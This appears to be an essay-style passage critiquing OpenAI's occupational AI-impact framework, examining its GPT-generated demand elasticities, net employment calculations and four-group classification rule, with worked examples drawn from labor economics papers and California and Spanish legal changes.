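This happened to court reporters in California four months after OpenAI published the framework. A state statute barred courts from electronically recording many civil hearings, including child custody and domestic violence cases, even when no court reporter was available. On August 10, 2026, in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct* (Guerrero, 2026), the California Supreme Court created an exception for people who can't afford to hire their own reporter. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero wrote that a court reporter's services "are not necessary to create an accurate and reliable verbatim record". Federal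 courts and many state courts already use recordings.

The old rule's requirement for a person had not guaranteed work for court reporters, and it had left many hearings without any record. Many California courts had too few reporters, for reasons that Guerrero calls "complex and disputed". The opinion cites an estimate that in the year to March 2024, courts held more than a million civil, family and probate hearings with no way to create an official transcript.

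The ruling covers only civil cases in which no official reporter is available. It may therefore eliminate few jobs at first, since there was mostly no reporter to replace. It also concerns how courts capture what people say, while Richmond's example concerns who certifies the transcript. Even so, courts now have an alternative when they can't find a reporter. Court reporters' unions have raised concerns about the quality of the results, according to KALW's *California Supreme Court rules that courts must allow electronic recordings of hearings* (2026).

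The legislature could still respond, because the court relied on common law, not the constitution, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026), though the court also warned lawmakers against trying to overturn the decision. For now, the need for a court reporter varies by state, and within California by the type of case and what the parties can afford, but the framework has one label for the whole country.

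Spain has moved in the opposite direction for the occupation that the strict version leaves unprotected. In December 2025 it adopted a customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), which applies to basic services and large companies. The law firm Monlex explains that these companies may not use bots as the only way to get help. Customers must be able to ask for a person from the main menu at any point, and companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average.

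The preference the framework ignores has thus become a legal requirement in one of the 27 countries the EU version covers. The EU version, published six months later, still puts customer service representatives in the residual category and uses the same labels for every country. The law requires companies to have some people available, not to keep as many as they have now. But the same is true of the certification rule for court reporters, which OpenAI does count as a reason the job needs a person, so this limit can't alone justify treating the two jobs differently.

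## Estimating how demand responds when prices fall

Even when a job still needs a person, the number of people employed depends partly on how much demand grows when prices fall. OpenAI's third measure, demand elasticity, estimates this response as the percentage change in the quantity customers want divided by the percentage change in price. In Richmond's example, a 10% price cut raises the quantity by 15%, so the elasticity is 1.5. Economists usually write this as −1.5 because price and quantity move in opposite directions, but the figures below omit the minus sign.

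Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, and a co-author use a calculator factory to explain why elasticity matters in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then new technology lets each make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm keeps one worker and lays off nine. If the lower price brings in orders for more than 100 a day, the firm has to hire. Imas generally expects employment to grow if the elasticity is above 1 and to shrink if it is below 1. This assumes that prices fall in line with costs, which they may not.

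### How OpenAI gets the numbers

Economists normally estimate elasticities from data on prices and sales. Because demand also affects prices, they look for a price change with some other cause, such as a new tax. No set of such estimates covers all 921 occupations, so OpenAI asked a language model for estimates instead.

For each occupation, OpenAI compiled an O*NET profile containing the title, description, core and supplemental tasks, and several levels of broader work activities. The model used this profile to identify what the occupation produces, such as legal advice or restaurant service. It then estimated how much more of that output people, firms, governments and other institutions would want over the next two to three years if lower production costs cut the customer price by 10% while quality and scope stayed the same. OpenAI told the model to ignore AI exposure and the demand for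 workers.

The prompt also included instructions for the model to give a higher elasticity if a lower price would bring in new buyers, more frequent purchases or more customization, and a lower one if something other than price limits the quantity. Richmond's examples of such limits include emergencies, legal mandates, public budgets, insurance reimbursement and licensing. Firefighting is a clear case because the number of fires doesn't depend on the price of fire services.

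Fixed budgets and licensing are questionable examples of what keeps elasticity low. If a school district has a fixed teaching budget and the price falls by 10%, it can buy about 11% more teaching, which is an elasticity of 1.1. A fixed budget doesn't push the elasticity toward zero, though a fixed number of classes would. Licensing is an odd reason for a low elasticity because it restricts who may sell a service, not how much of it customers want. The EU version adapts the same procedure, but Richmond writes that its estimate excludes licensing. If the US version includes licensing, a license can affect an occupation's classification twice, through human necessity and through demand.

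Richmond reports that occupations in health, care, regulation and core public services tend to get lower elasticities than those in sales, marketing, travel and entertainment. This pattern is plausible, but it matches the guidance in the prompt, so it isn't independent evidence that the estimates are right.

A more basic difficulty is that many occupations produce something that has no customer price. Richmond's list of outputs includes "management oversight" and "administrative support", which companies mostly produce for themselves. If a carmaker's bookkeeping becomes 10% cheaper, the price of its cars barely changes, so the company has roughly the same number of transactions to record. Other occupations produce something together, as cooks, waiters and dishwashers do with a restaurant meal. A 10% cut in the price of meals might fill many more tables, but making only the waiters' work 10%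 cheaper would cut the price of a meal by much less. The published description doesn't explain how the model should handle these cases.

The scenario also covers only a small price change. A company that would order a second logo at 10% off wouldn't order fifty if logos were almost free. Richmond acknowledges that AI could eventually cut costs so far that demand can't keep up, even in occupations with high elasticity, and considers this potentially critical in the long run.

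It isn't clear which model produced the numbers. Richmond names GPT-5.4 in the main text but GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, in the appendix on elasticity. OpenAI may have used both at different stages, or one of the names may be a mistake. The report doesn't show whether the two models give similar answers.

### The published values

OpenAI has published few of the estimates. The table shows the US figures that Richmond gives, along with the median from the EU version. The last column is calculated from the elasticities.

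| Occupation | Version | Elasticity | Extra demand after a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health aides | US | 0.8 | 8% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | US | 0.8 | 8% |
| Childcare workers | US | 0.7 | 7% |
| Teachers | US | 0.3 to 0.45 | 3% to 4.5% |
| Median occupation | EU | about 0.7 | about 7% |

For other occupations, Richmond gives only a rough position. Demand is among the least elastic for firefighters, "somewhat elastic" for physical therapists, editors and dental hygienists, and among the most elastic for software developers and graphic designers. The accompanying chart's scale runs from 0 to 1.8.

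The EU version also rates demand for renewable energy consultants as elastic, like demand for travel agents, because lower prices can make more projects worthwhile. It rates demand for nurses and secondary-school literature teachers as inelastic. Demand for customer service representatives is rated "unit elastic", which means an elasticity of about 1. That is the boundary in Imas's rule, so a small error could change the expected effect on employment from growth to decline.

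Richmond names home health aides alongside firefighters as examples of the least elastic occupations, but gives the aides an elasticity of 0.8, about twice the value for teachers and slightly above the European median. The "least elastic" description is probably wrong. Many families who could use a home health aide go without one because of the cost, so demand is unlikely to be so unresponsive to price.

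### The comparison with earlier research

Richmond writes that the estimates are "largely consistent" with the economics literature and gives two examples. The first is a 2013 paper by Autor and Dorn, which Richmond cites for the view that demand for manual work is often relatively inelastic. Richmond says the estimates show the same pattern for home health aides, childcare workers, and maids and housekeeping cleaners.

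All three manual occupations have elasticities below 1, so demand for their work is inelastic. But this is a weak test, because more than half of European occupations are also below 1. They are at or slightly above the European median, while teachers, whose work is much less manual, are well below it. The published numbers therefore don't show that demand for manual work is less elastic than demand for other work. The US median would allow a better comparison, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

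The second example is a 2025 study of Wisconsin teachers by Angerhofer and colleagues, which found an elasticity of 0.72. Richmond compares this with OpenAI's range of 0.3 to 0.45 for teachers. The Wisconsin figure is 1.6 to 2.4 times as large, so the two would not agree well if they measured the same thing.

The Wisconsin figure probably doesn't measure what OpenAI asked about. Richmond calls it a "labor supply demand elasticity", which combines two concepts. Labor supply is how many people want to teach at a given wage, and labor demand is how many teachers schools want to employ. Richmond reports the figure with a minus sign, which suggests labor demand, because employers usually want fewer workers when wages rise. OpenAI asked about demand for what teachers produce and explicitly excluded demand for the teachers themselves.

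The two are related. A standard result in labor economics, the Hicks-Marshall rule, connects them for a competitive business:

Labor demand elasticity = (labor's share of costs × output demand elasticity) + (other inputs' share of costs × elasticity of substitution)

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily an employer can replace workers with other inputs, such as software, when relative costs change. Suppose teachers account for 80% of a school's costs. If schools can replace teachers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, a labor demand elasticity of 0.72 implies an output demand elasticity of 0.4, which is within OpenAI's range. If teachers are hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same 0.72 implies an output demand elasticity of nearly 0.8, far outside that range. The cost share and substitution figures are invented, and public schools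 aren't competitive businesses, but the example shows that the Wisconsin result can't confirm OpenAI's estimate without more information about how schools operate.

The same confusion appears elsewhere in the US report. In the main text, Richmond says GPT-5.4 estimated the response of "demand for workers", and the introduction refers to a "labor demand elasticity measure". The appendix and the EU version say the estimates are for demand for output. The appendix describes the procedure in the most detail, so it is more likely to be right.

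Richmond also finds almost no correlation between elasticity and theoretical exposure, and takes this as a reason to look at demand as well as exposure. The low correlation shows that the elasticity measure adds something that exposure leaves out, but it doesn't show that the elasticities are accurate, because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with exposure.

### The case for using GPT's estimates

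Richmond describes the approach as "in the spirit of" *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), which gives the best available evidence for using a language model to measure things. The paper tested how closely GPT models match human judgments about texts and other material. OpenAI supported the research, and two of the three researchers worked there at the time.

The largest test used more than 1,000 yes-or-no labeling tasks from over 300 human-labeled datasets. A typical task was to decide whether a news article was about sports or whether a political speech opposed immigration. On the median task, the best models matched the human label 85% of the time. The match rate ranged from about 70% to 95% for the middle half of tasks and was only around 50% at the tenth percentile.

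Asirvatham and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 or an individual human rater came closer to the human consensus, much as Gan did with Claude. They used 23 attributes, including the politeness of online comments, the formality of sentences and features of countries' political systems. GPT-5 did better than the typical rater on 13 attributes and worse on three, with no clear difference on the other seven.

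The wording of the prompt made little difference. The researchers rewrote their standard prompt in 100 ways, including mock-archaic English and text-message slang, and used each version to rate 300 passages from State of the Union speeches. The average correlation with the original ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.98 across attributes.

Another experiment tested whether GPT based its ratings on the text itself or on related clues. The researchers generated 1,000 fictional speeches by politicians from Britain's Labour Party that didn't mention the environment, then added a pro-environment paragraph to a copy of each. The speeches scored an average of 94 out of 100 for being pro-environment with the paragraph and 2 without it, although the versions without it still scored 94 for being left-wing. GPT's environmental ratings evidently weren't based on the speaker's left-wing politics.

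### Labeling a text and estimating an elasticity

These results are good evidence that GPT can label texts about as well as people can. But when GPT labels a speech, the speech contains the information required for the label. An O*NET profile of graphic designers describes their work, but not their prices, their customers or how much those customers buy. The model has to infer the elasticity from clues, such as whether the work seems optional or is part of an emergency service.

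The experiment with the Labour speeches tested for something close to this. Asirvatham and colleagues call it "shortcut inference" when a model infers an attribute from things that tend to go with it, instead of reading it from the text. They found little sign of it in labeling, but OpenAI's procedure depends on it for elasticities, because the model can't read them from the profile.

As a rule of thumb for when to use GPT, Asirvatham and colleagues also suggest asking whether you could measure the same thing yourself with enough time. A person can read a speech and judge how optimistic it is, but however long they studied a job description, they couldn't work out the elasticity of demand for graphic design without data on prices and sales.

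Some of the paper's tests are closer to OpenAI's task, because GPT had to draw on knowledge from outside a text. In one, it received only the name of a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and rated attributes such as freedom of the press. GPT-5's ratings correlated with those of experts at about 0.71 on average. In another, GPT used its general knowledge to estimate public opinion in different countries, and its answers correlated well with the World Values Survey.

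In the most convincing of these tests, GPT searched the web for information on consumer habits in each US county, wrote a report, and rated how willing residents were to borrow money. The ratings closely tracked average credit scores that researchers published only after the model's training had ended, so the model couldn't have memorized the scores.

It is therefore plausible that GPT can also produce useful estimates of demand. But there is much less text about how many more logos companies would buy at a 10% discount than about press freedom or people's debts. An elasticity is also harder to estimate because it measures the effect of a price change that may never have happened.

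These tests mostly show that GPT can rank things in roughly the right order, but OpenAI also needs the values to be accurate. If every estimate were 20% too high, the estimates would still correlate perfectly with the true values, but an occupation with a true elasticity of 0.9 would be estimated at 1.08, on the wrong side of Imas's boundary. GPT can probably tell that demand for firefighting responds less to price than demand for graphic design, but it is much less clear that it can distinguish an elasticity of 0.9 from one of 1.1.

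The uncertainty about which model OpenAI used matters here too. In the labeling tests, the small GPT-5-mini did almost as well as GPT-5. But when Asirvatham and colleagues needed facts about 37,000 technologies, such as when each came into wide use, they chose GPT-5 because it was "larger and more knowledge-rich". Estimating an elasticity also requires knowledge, so good results from small models on labeling tasks don't show that GPT-5.4-mini would be good enough.

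### The case for checking a sample

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that researchers should use a model's measurements only with a validation sample, a smaller set of cases that the researchers also measure with a method they trust to see what kinds of errors the model makes.

To show why this matters, they had five OpenAI models label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine different prompts. They estimated how the labels related to the company's stock returns over the next one to ten days. The estimates varied widely with the model and the prompt, and some had opposite signs. They found similar variation when they had models label the topics of 10,000 bills in Congress and related the topics to facts about the bills' sponsors, such as their party.

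This can be consistent with the finding that prompts make little difference, because Asirvatham and colleagues looked at how similar the ratings were, while Ludwig and colleagues looked at the conclusions researchers would draw from them. Two nearly identical sets of labels can still lead to different conclusions if the few differences are concentrated in the cases that affect the result. For example, GPT might overestimate demand mainly for creative and technical work, perhaps because people write so much about its potential to grow. The estimates could then look accurate on average, even though the framework's predictions of job growth were wrong for many of those occupations.

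Researchers can correct such errors with a validation sample. Human annotators had already labeled the bills, so Ludwig and colleagues could simulate a study with 5,000 bills in which researchers see the human labels for only 250. They used those 250 to estimate how the model's errors affected the result, then subtracted that effect. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, but the corrected ones were close to the right answer and more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. The method still worked with 125 human labels. The results therefore support using language models in research, provided that someone checks a sample.

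Asirvatham and colleagues are less strict. They consider a small manual check useful but "not necessary in many cases", and leave researchers to judge whether their task is similar enough to the ones in the paper. Estimating an elasticity isn't very similar, so even under this advice OpenAI has reason to check its numbers.

When there is no validation sample, Ludwig and colleagues first ask whether a trustworthy measurement could exist in principle. If it couldn't, researchers may end up studying the model's outputs instead of the world, and it would be unclear whether they should redo their work whenever a new model comes out. Elasticities could be measured, at least for services that customers buy directly, by lowering the price and seeing how much more people buy. Doing this for hundreds of occupations would be expensive, but a sample would be more manageable.

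OpenAI could start by collecting reliable published estimates for a few dozen occupations and comparing them with the model's answers. But those studies may be in the model's training data. When Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills, it completed 344 of them word for word. A model might similarly reproduce the published elasticity of a service that economists have studied and give much less accurate estimates for the rest. Studies published after the model's training would provide a fairer test, though economists would still tend to study services with good price data.

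An easier check would be to repeat the procedure with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and with several versions of the prompt, and report how many occupations change groups. This would show how much the classification depends on choices that shouldn't matter, though not whether the estimates are correct.

### The missing data

Richmond calls elasticity "the least directly observed object in the current framework". The report describes the values as "GPT-generated proxies" that can't replace high-quality causal evidence. This is a major limitation because the prediction that some occupations will grow depends on demand.

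Imas's argument implies that we can't determine AI's effect on employment without elasticities, which measure how much demand responds to price, even if we know exactly what AI can do. According to the magazine The Argument, Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data. An obvious place to start would be prices and sales of the services that AI is making cheaper.

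The framework does not measure how many tasks a job has. Imas and the co-author argue that this number matters in addition to elasticity, because an employer gains much more from automating the last remaining task in a job than from automating one of twenty. They therefore worry more about truck drivers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure but many different tasks.

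In the EU version, Richmond's questions for future research include how much additional demand and employment follow when AI lowers prices, "and over what period".

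## Turning higher productivity into a change in employment

Extra demand adds jobs only if it requires more labor than AI saves. OpenAI estimates how employment in an occupation would change if workers became 10% more productive at the tasks AI can affect, and calls this the net employment effect. It is the sum of a direct effect (the fall in labor needed to produce the same output) and a scale effect (the rise in labor needed because customers want more). The EU version counts a highly exposed occupation as growing with AI only if the net effect is above zero.

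### How OpenAI estimates the two effects

Richmond gives no formula for either effect in the US report. In the appendix to the EU version, Richmond describes a separate "productivity-effects pass" that produced both numbers for each occupation, and calls the results "model-based". OpenAI therefore most likely had a language model estimate the two effects directly instead of calculating them from exposure and elasticity. The procedure's name includes "us-production", which suggests that OpenAI adapted it from the US version, but neither document confirms this.

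The scale effect is broader than the elasticity, for which the model had to assume that quality stays the same. The scale effect also includes demand from faster delivery, better quality, wider access and new uses. If less paperwork lets physical therapists see patients a week sooner, some people who would have given up waiting will come, even at the same price. It makes sense to count these patients, but OpenAI hasn't published how much of the scale effect comes from prices.

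Separate estimates can also contradict each other. Richmond calls elasticity the "demand-side input" behind the net effect in the US report, but doesn't explain in the EU appendix whether the model was given the elasticity when it estimated the scale effect. If it wasn't, the model could have rated demand for a service as elastic in one step and predicted little extra demand in the other.

### A simple version of the calculation

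The basic logic can be written as a short formula, which is reconstructed from OpenAI's definitions and is not OpenAI's own method. It covers only the extra demand that comes from lower prices. In the formula, s is the share of working time spent on exposed tasks, e is the elasticity of demand, and p is the fraction of the labor saving that is passed on as a lower price.

1. Workers become 10% more productive at tasks that take up a share s of their time. The labor needed for the same output falls by about 0.1 × s, which is the direct effect.
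2. The price falls by a fraction p of that saving, or 0.1 × s × p.
3. Customers respond by buying more. The quantity rises by e times the fall in price, or 0.1 × s × p × e, and the labor needed rises by about the same percentage. This is the scale effect.
4. Adding the two effects gives the net effect:

Net employment effect ≈ 0.1 × s × (e × p − 1)

The formula is approximate and works only for small changes. The table applies it to three invented cases.

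| Case | s | e | p | Direct effect | Scale effect | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic demand, full saving in the price | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 | −8% | +12% | +4% |
| Inelastic demand, full saving in the price | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | −9% | +5.4% | −3.6% |
| Elastic demand, part of the saving in the price | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −8% | +7.2% | −0.8% |

When p is 1, the formula reproduces Imas's rule that employment grows if the elasticity is above 1. It also fits Richmond's comment that the median European elasticity of about 0.7 "would not fully offset" the labor savings. An occupation with that elasticity and 60% exposure would lose 1.8% of its jobs.

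Exposure affects how much employment changes, but not whether it rises or falls. Once an occupation is exposed enough for the framework to consider it, whether its employment grows depends only on whether e × p is above 1.

### How much of the saving reaches customers

Demand is equally elastic in the first and third cases, but a 4% gain in employment becomes a 0.8% loss because only 60% of the saving shows up in the price. The elasticity needed to break even is 1/p, so it rises from 1 to about 1.67. If p were 0.5, the break-even elasticity would be 2, which is beyond the end of the scale on OpenAI's US elasticity chart. If p were below about 0.56 everywhere, lower prices alone could not put any occupation on that scale into the growth group. OpenAI puts 12% of jobs in that group, so its model must implicitly depend on either most of the saving reaching customers or better and faster service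 bringing in a lot of extra demand.

p can realistically be well below 1 even when pass-through, the share of a firm's cost saving that reaches customers, is 100%. Suppose lawyers' pay makes up 60% of a law firm's fees, and the rest covers rent, other staff and profit. If the firm needs 8% less of the lawyers' time, it can cut fees by only 4.8%, so p is 4.8/8, or 0.6. If the firm keeps a quarter of the saving as profit, p falls to 0.45 and the break-even elasticity rises to 2.2.

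The AI also costs money, which leaves less of the saving to pass on. *Complements or Substitutes?* (2026) models how devices that automate insulin delivery affect demand for clinical care. When a device takes over another task, demand for clinicians' work falls, and the cost saving can offset this only if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and the saving is large enough. A device that costs almost as much as the work it replaces could therefore reduce clinical work even if demand is elastic.

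In the third case, a rise in demand of about 0.8% from shorter waits or higher quality would bring the net effect back to zero. Richmond acknowledges in the EU version that pass-through is "not separately observed", so an occupation can enter or leave the growth group because of a number that OpenAI hasn't measured.

### Gains much larger than 10%

OpenAI tests a 10% productivity gain, which is small compared with the 100% gain implied by its exposure measure. That measure is based on halving the time a task takes, which doubles productivity.

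With gains that large, employment could fall even in the occupation that grows in the table. If AI halves the time for the exposed 80% of the work, the labor needed for the same output falls by 40%. Suppose the price also falls by 40%, and each dollar off the price adds as many sales as the first. Sales then rise by 60%, and the firm needs 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 times as much labor as before, so employment falls by 4%.

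This happens because the elasticity falls from 1.5 to about 0.56 as the price drops and sales grow, so each further 1% price cut increases sales by a smaller percentage. If the elasticity stayed at 1.5, employment would rise by 29%. Which result is closer to the truth depends on how much unmet demand exists at much lower prices.

*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, discusses an even more extreme case. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. If the service stays the same, customers would have to buy ten times as much of it to keep everyone employed. But Gans points out that the service may change, because workers can put the time they save into the remaining tasks.

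### When tasks depend on one another

Richmond's caveats link to two National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working papers about how tasks fit together. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) develops the idea that workers can concentrate on the tasks left after others are automated. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this type of model, the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so one badly done task can spoil the whole product.

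Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. The output is then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If AI takes over two of the tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. Even if AI did its two tasks only half as well as the worker used to, output would still be 1 × 1 × 4 × 4 = 16.

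In the model, this person becomes much more valuable and their pay can rise, even though an exposure measure would treat half of their work as automated. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices that simply add up tasks "will overstate displacement" when tasks complement one another. OpenAI's direct effect has the same problem if it counts every hour saved as a reduction in labor, as the reconstruction does. In practice, workers may use some of those hours to do better work, which could also attract more customers.

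The example exaggerates the benefit, though, because in it quality keeps rising in proportion to the time spent. A lawyer with twice as long to plan a strategy probably won't come up with one twice as good.

The other NBER paper, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), looks at the order in which people do their tasks. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI might do the three middle steps in one go, with the data scientist checking only the draft. Checking once saves time, but the AI has to get all three steps right and try again if it fails. The expected time is therefore the time to check the draft divided by the probability that all three steps succeed.

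This makes the order of tasks important. In one of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. An easy step takes 8 units of time by hand. Prompting the AI and checking its work takes 6, but the AI succeeds only 70% of the time, so using it for one easy step takes 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6 units on average, and doing the step by hand is faster. If the two easy steps come one after the other, though, AI can do both in 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 units, compared with 16 by hand. If hard steps separate them, the firm uses no AI. The labor saving is therefore 13% in the first case and zero in the second, even though the tasks and the exposure are identical.

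Chaining can also automate work that AI does badly. In another example, AI succeeds only 30% of the time at the second of three steps, and a person would do that step faster. Having AI do all three steps is still best because the final result is quick to check. This takes 15.6 units of human time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whoever is better at it. Gans and Goldfarb give reasons to think that exposure overstates the loss of work, but Demirer and colleagues show that exposure can overstate or understate that loss.

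Both papers also predict that change comes in jumps. In a two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, raising AI quality from 0.5 to 0.92 on a scale of 0 to 1 reduces human time from 14 units to about 10.3. Raising quality from 0.92 to 1 reduces human time to 4 units, because the firm starts chaining the steps once quality passes roughly 0.92. An employer might therefore change nothing for years and then reorganize a whole workflow at once, which an estimate based on a smooth 10% gain would miss.

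There is some evidence for the chaining theory. Demirer and colleagues combined the human exposure labels from 2023 with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, and found that the tasks people use Claude for tend to be next to each other in a workflow. When similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is more likely to do the step in workflows where it also does the neighboring steps. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI does less of the work when those steps are more scattered.

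These are correlations from an early stage of adoption. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini order each occupation's tasks. They found the same patterns in a separate set of business processes where practitioners supplied the order of tasks. OpenAI could use a similar method to test whether the order of tasks changes its estimates of the direct effect.

### Wages and other occupations

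The net employment effect covers the number of workers, not their pay, which can move in the opposite direction. Gans describes an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that the outcome depends on which tasks disappear. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people can do it, so wages may rise while employment falls. If AI takes over the hardest part of a job instead, more people qualify, and employment may rise while wages fall.

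An occupation in the growth group could therefore still become worse paid. Wages also affect employment, because if pay rises, the firm has less of the saving to pass on to customers.

Past automation has had large effects on pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, attribute 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative wages among groups of workers who specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Freund and Mann (2025) model the effects of AI and find that changing the tasks that make up a job can greatly affect earnings, with effects that vary widely among workers.

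The calculation also treats occupations as fixed, but employers can move tasks from one job to another. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI starts reading scans. The hospital could have radiologists monitor the AI as well as talk to other doctors, or it could give the monitoring to a specialist. The number of radiologists would depend on which it chose. Demirer and colleagues find that AI could make jobs either broader or narrower, because it makes it easier for one person to do many tasks but also easier to hand work to someone else.

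Occupations also affect one another through prices. AI that helps a law firm's paralegals would also help its lawyers. If fees fell as a result, new clients would bring more work for paralegals too. Estimating each occupation separately could miss this extra demand.

Layoffs can also reduce demand elsewhere, because people who lose their jobs spend less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that this leads firms to automate too much, because a firm that replaces workers gets the full cost saving while other firms bear most of the lost sales. Richmond acknowledges that the framework doesn't fully capture such feedback through incomes and prices. If many occupations shed workers at once, demand could be weaker than the estimates for individual occupations imply, even in occupations that OpenAI expects to grow.

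## The rule that sorts occupations into four groups

Once OpenAI has estimated an occupation's exposure, net employment effect and human necessity, three yes-or-no questions are enough to choose its group. Richmond shows them in the US report as a flowchart, which amounts to a short algorithm:

1. Exposure: is extensive use of AI possible in the occupation? If not, the group is "less immediate change".
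2. Net employment effect: if extensive use is possible, is AI likely to reduce the number of workers needed? If not, the group is "grow with AI".
3. Human necessity: if AI is likely to reduce the number of workers, could the work go on with much less human involvement? If not, the group is "will reorganize". If so, it is "higher automation risk".

Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. The four combinations with low exposure lead to "less immediate change", and the two with high exposure and no loss of workers lead to "grow with AI". Human necessity therefore affects the grouping only when an occupation is highly exposed and AI would reduce the number of workers. About 42% of US jobs are in such occupations.

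### What each group assumes

The rule for "less immediate change" rests on the assumption that AI won't soon change a job much if it can affect only a small share of the working time. But Richmond writes in the introduction that a moderately exposed job may still face disruption if the exposed tasks are central to it, the need for a person is flexible, and lower prices don't raise demand. A dispatcher, for instance, might spend 30% of the week matching drivers to orders and the rest on chores that exist only because a person does the matching. Richmond thinks some administrative roles fit this pattern, but the rule can't identify them because it assigns occupations below the exposure cutoff to a group before applying any test of necessity or demand.

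"Grow with AI" assumes that people will do the additional work that lower prices bring in. That assumption is reasonable for physical therapists, because each new patient needs someone to treat them. It is more doubtful for travel agents, whose work doesn't require a person, according to the EU version. If software can plan a trip without an agent, lower prices may bring new customers to the software rather than to agents. The flowchart doesn't account for this, because it skips the question about human involvement for any occupation with a positive net effect.

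The groups don't rank occupations by expected job losses, even though their names suggest that they do. Occupations that will reorganize keep some people, but the rule doesn't limit how many jobs they lose. If two occupations both have a net employment effect of −4% and only one requires a license, the rule puts the licensed one in the group that will reorganize and the other in the group at higher automation risk. A reorganizing occupation with an effect of −4% would also lose a larger share of its jobs than one at higher automation risk with an effect of −1%.

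OpenAI assumes that work in the "higher automation risk" group can go on with much less human involvement because it found no requirement for a person. That doesn't follow for an occupation with 55% exposure, whose workers spend 45% of their time on tasks that a language model can't speed up much. Most occupations in the group are probably more exposed than this, since the average is 90%. But the rule treats an occupation just above the cutoff the same as one that AI could affect almost completely.

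### The cutoffs

The US report shows cutoffs only on a chart that plots occupations by exposure and net employment effect, not in its description of the rule. A vertical line marks the point where "strongly AI-applicable" tasks take up roughly 15 hours of a 40-hour week, or 37.5%. Its label is "Half-week cutoff", although half of a 40-hour week is 20 hours. A horizontal line marks a net employment effect of zero. Richmond doesn't confirm that OpenAI used these exact lines to sort the occupations.

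In the EU version, Richmond explicitly states that an occupation needs at least 50% total theoretical exposure to leave the "less immediate change" group, and a net employment effect above zero to enter the growth group. Of the 2,609 European occupation titles, 136 have no exposure score or group because OpenAI had no usable American match for them.

Richmond gives several reasons for not reusing the 15-hour line in Europe, including that the European data on task time are less complete and that 15 hours is a larger share of the week in countries with shorter working hours. But shorter hours can explain only part of the change. Fifteen hours is about 42% of a 36-hour week and reaches 50% only in a 30-hour week.

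A more important reason for the 50% cutoff in Europe is that it "best preserves" the American division between low and higher exposure after OpenAI matches US occupations to European ones. This makes the two versions easier to compare, but it also carries any mistake in the US cutoff over to Europe. The "less immediate change" group has a similar share of jobs in both versions, 46% in the US and 47% in Europe, but this is weak evidence that the cutoff is right because the European cutoff was chosen to reproduce the US division. Neither document explains why the line is at 15 hours rather than 10 or 20.

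### Employment effects close to zero

OpenAI's descriptions of the rule conflict most when the net employment effect is close to zero. In the US report, Richmond defines jobs at higher automation risk as those with high exposure, weak human necessity and an "insufficient or ambiguous demand offset". By that definition, a highly exposed occupation with little need for a person belongs in this group even if it is unclear whether new demand would make up for the labor saved.

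The text below the main chart in the EU version makes an exception for ambiguous cases. A highly exposed occupation that doesn't need a person moves to the reorganization group instead of higher automation risk if its estimated decline is no more than 0.5%. Richmond's classification appendix in the same document omits this exception and puts every highly exposed occupation that doesn't need a person in the higher automation risk group unless the estimated effect is positive. The table applies each description to an occupation of this kind and counts an effect close to zero as "ambiguous".

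| Net employment effect | US flowchart | US definitions | EU chart text | EU appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Grow with AI | Higher automation risk | Higher automation risk | Higher automation risk |
| −0.3% | Higher automation risk | Higher automation risk | Will reorganize | Higher automation risk |
| −0.8% | Higher automation risk | Higher automation risk | Higher automation risk | Higher automation risk |

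The US flowchart counts an occupation with an effect of exactly zero as growing, because AI doesn't reduce the number of workers. The EU chart text makes an exception for declines of up to 0.5% but not for an effect of zero, so an occupation with a small decline lands in a milder group than one with no decline. This looks like a drafting mistake, but it could affect real occupations. Language models often give round numbers, so a direct effect of −4% and a scale effect of +4% would not be surprising.

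Half a percentage point is also a wide margin for these estimates. The vertical scale on the US chart runs only from −4% to +4%, so the exception covers an eighth of the negative range. Occupations with lower exposure qualify more easily. In the simplified formula from the previous section, an occupation with 50% exposure has a direct effect of −5%, so it qualifies if new demand makes up for at least 90% of the labor saved. At 100% exposure, the threshold is 95%.

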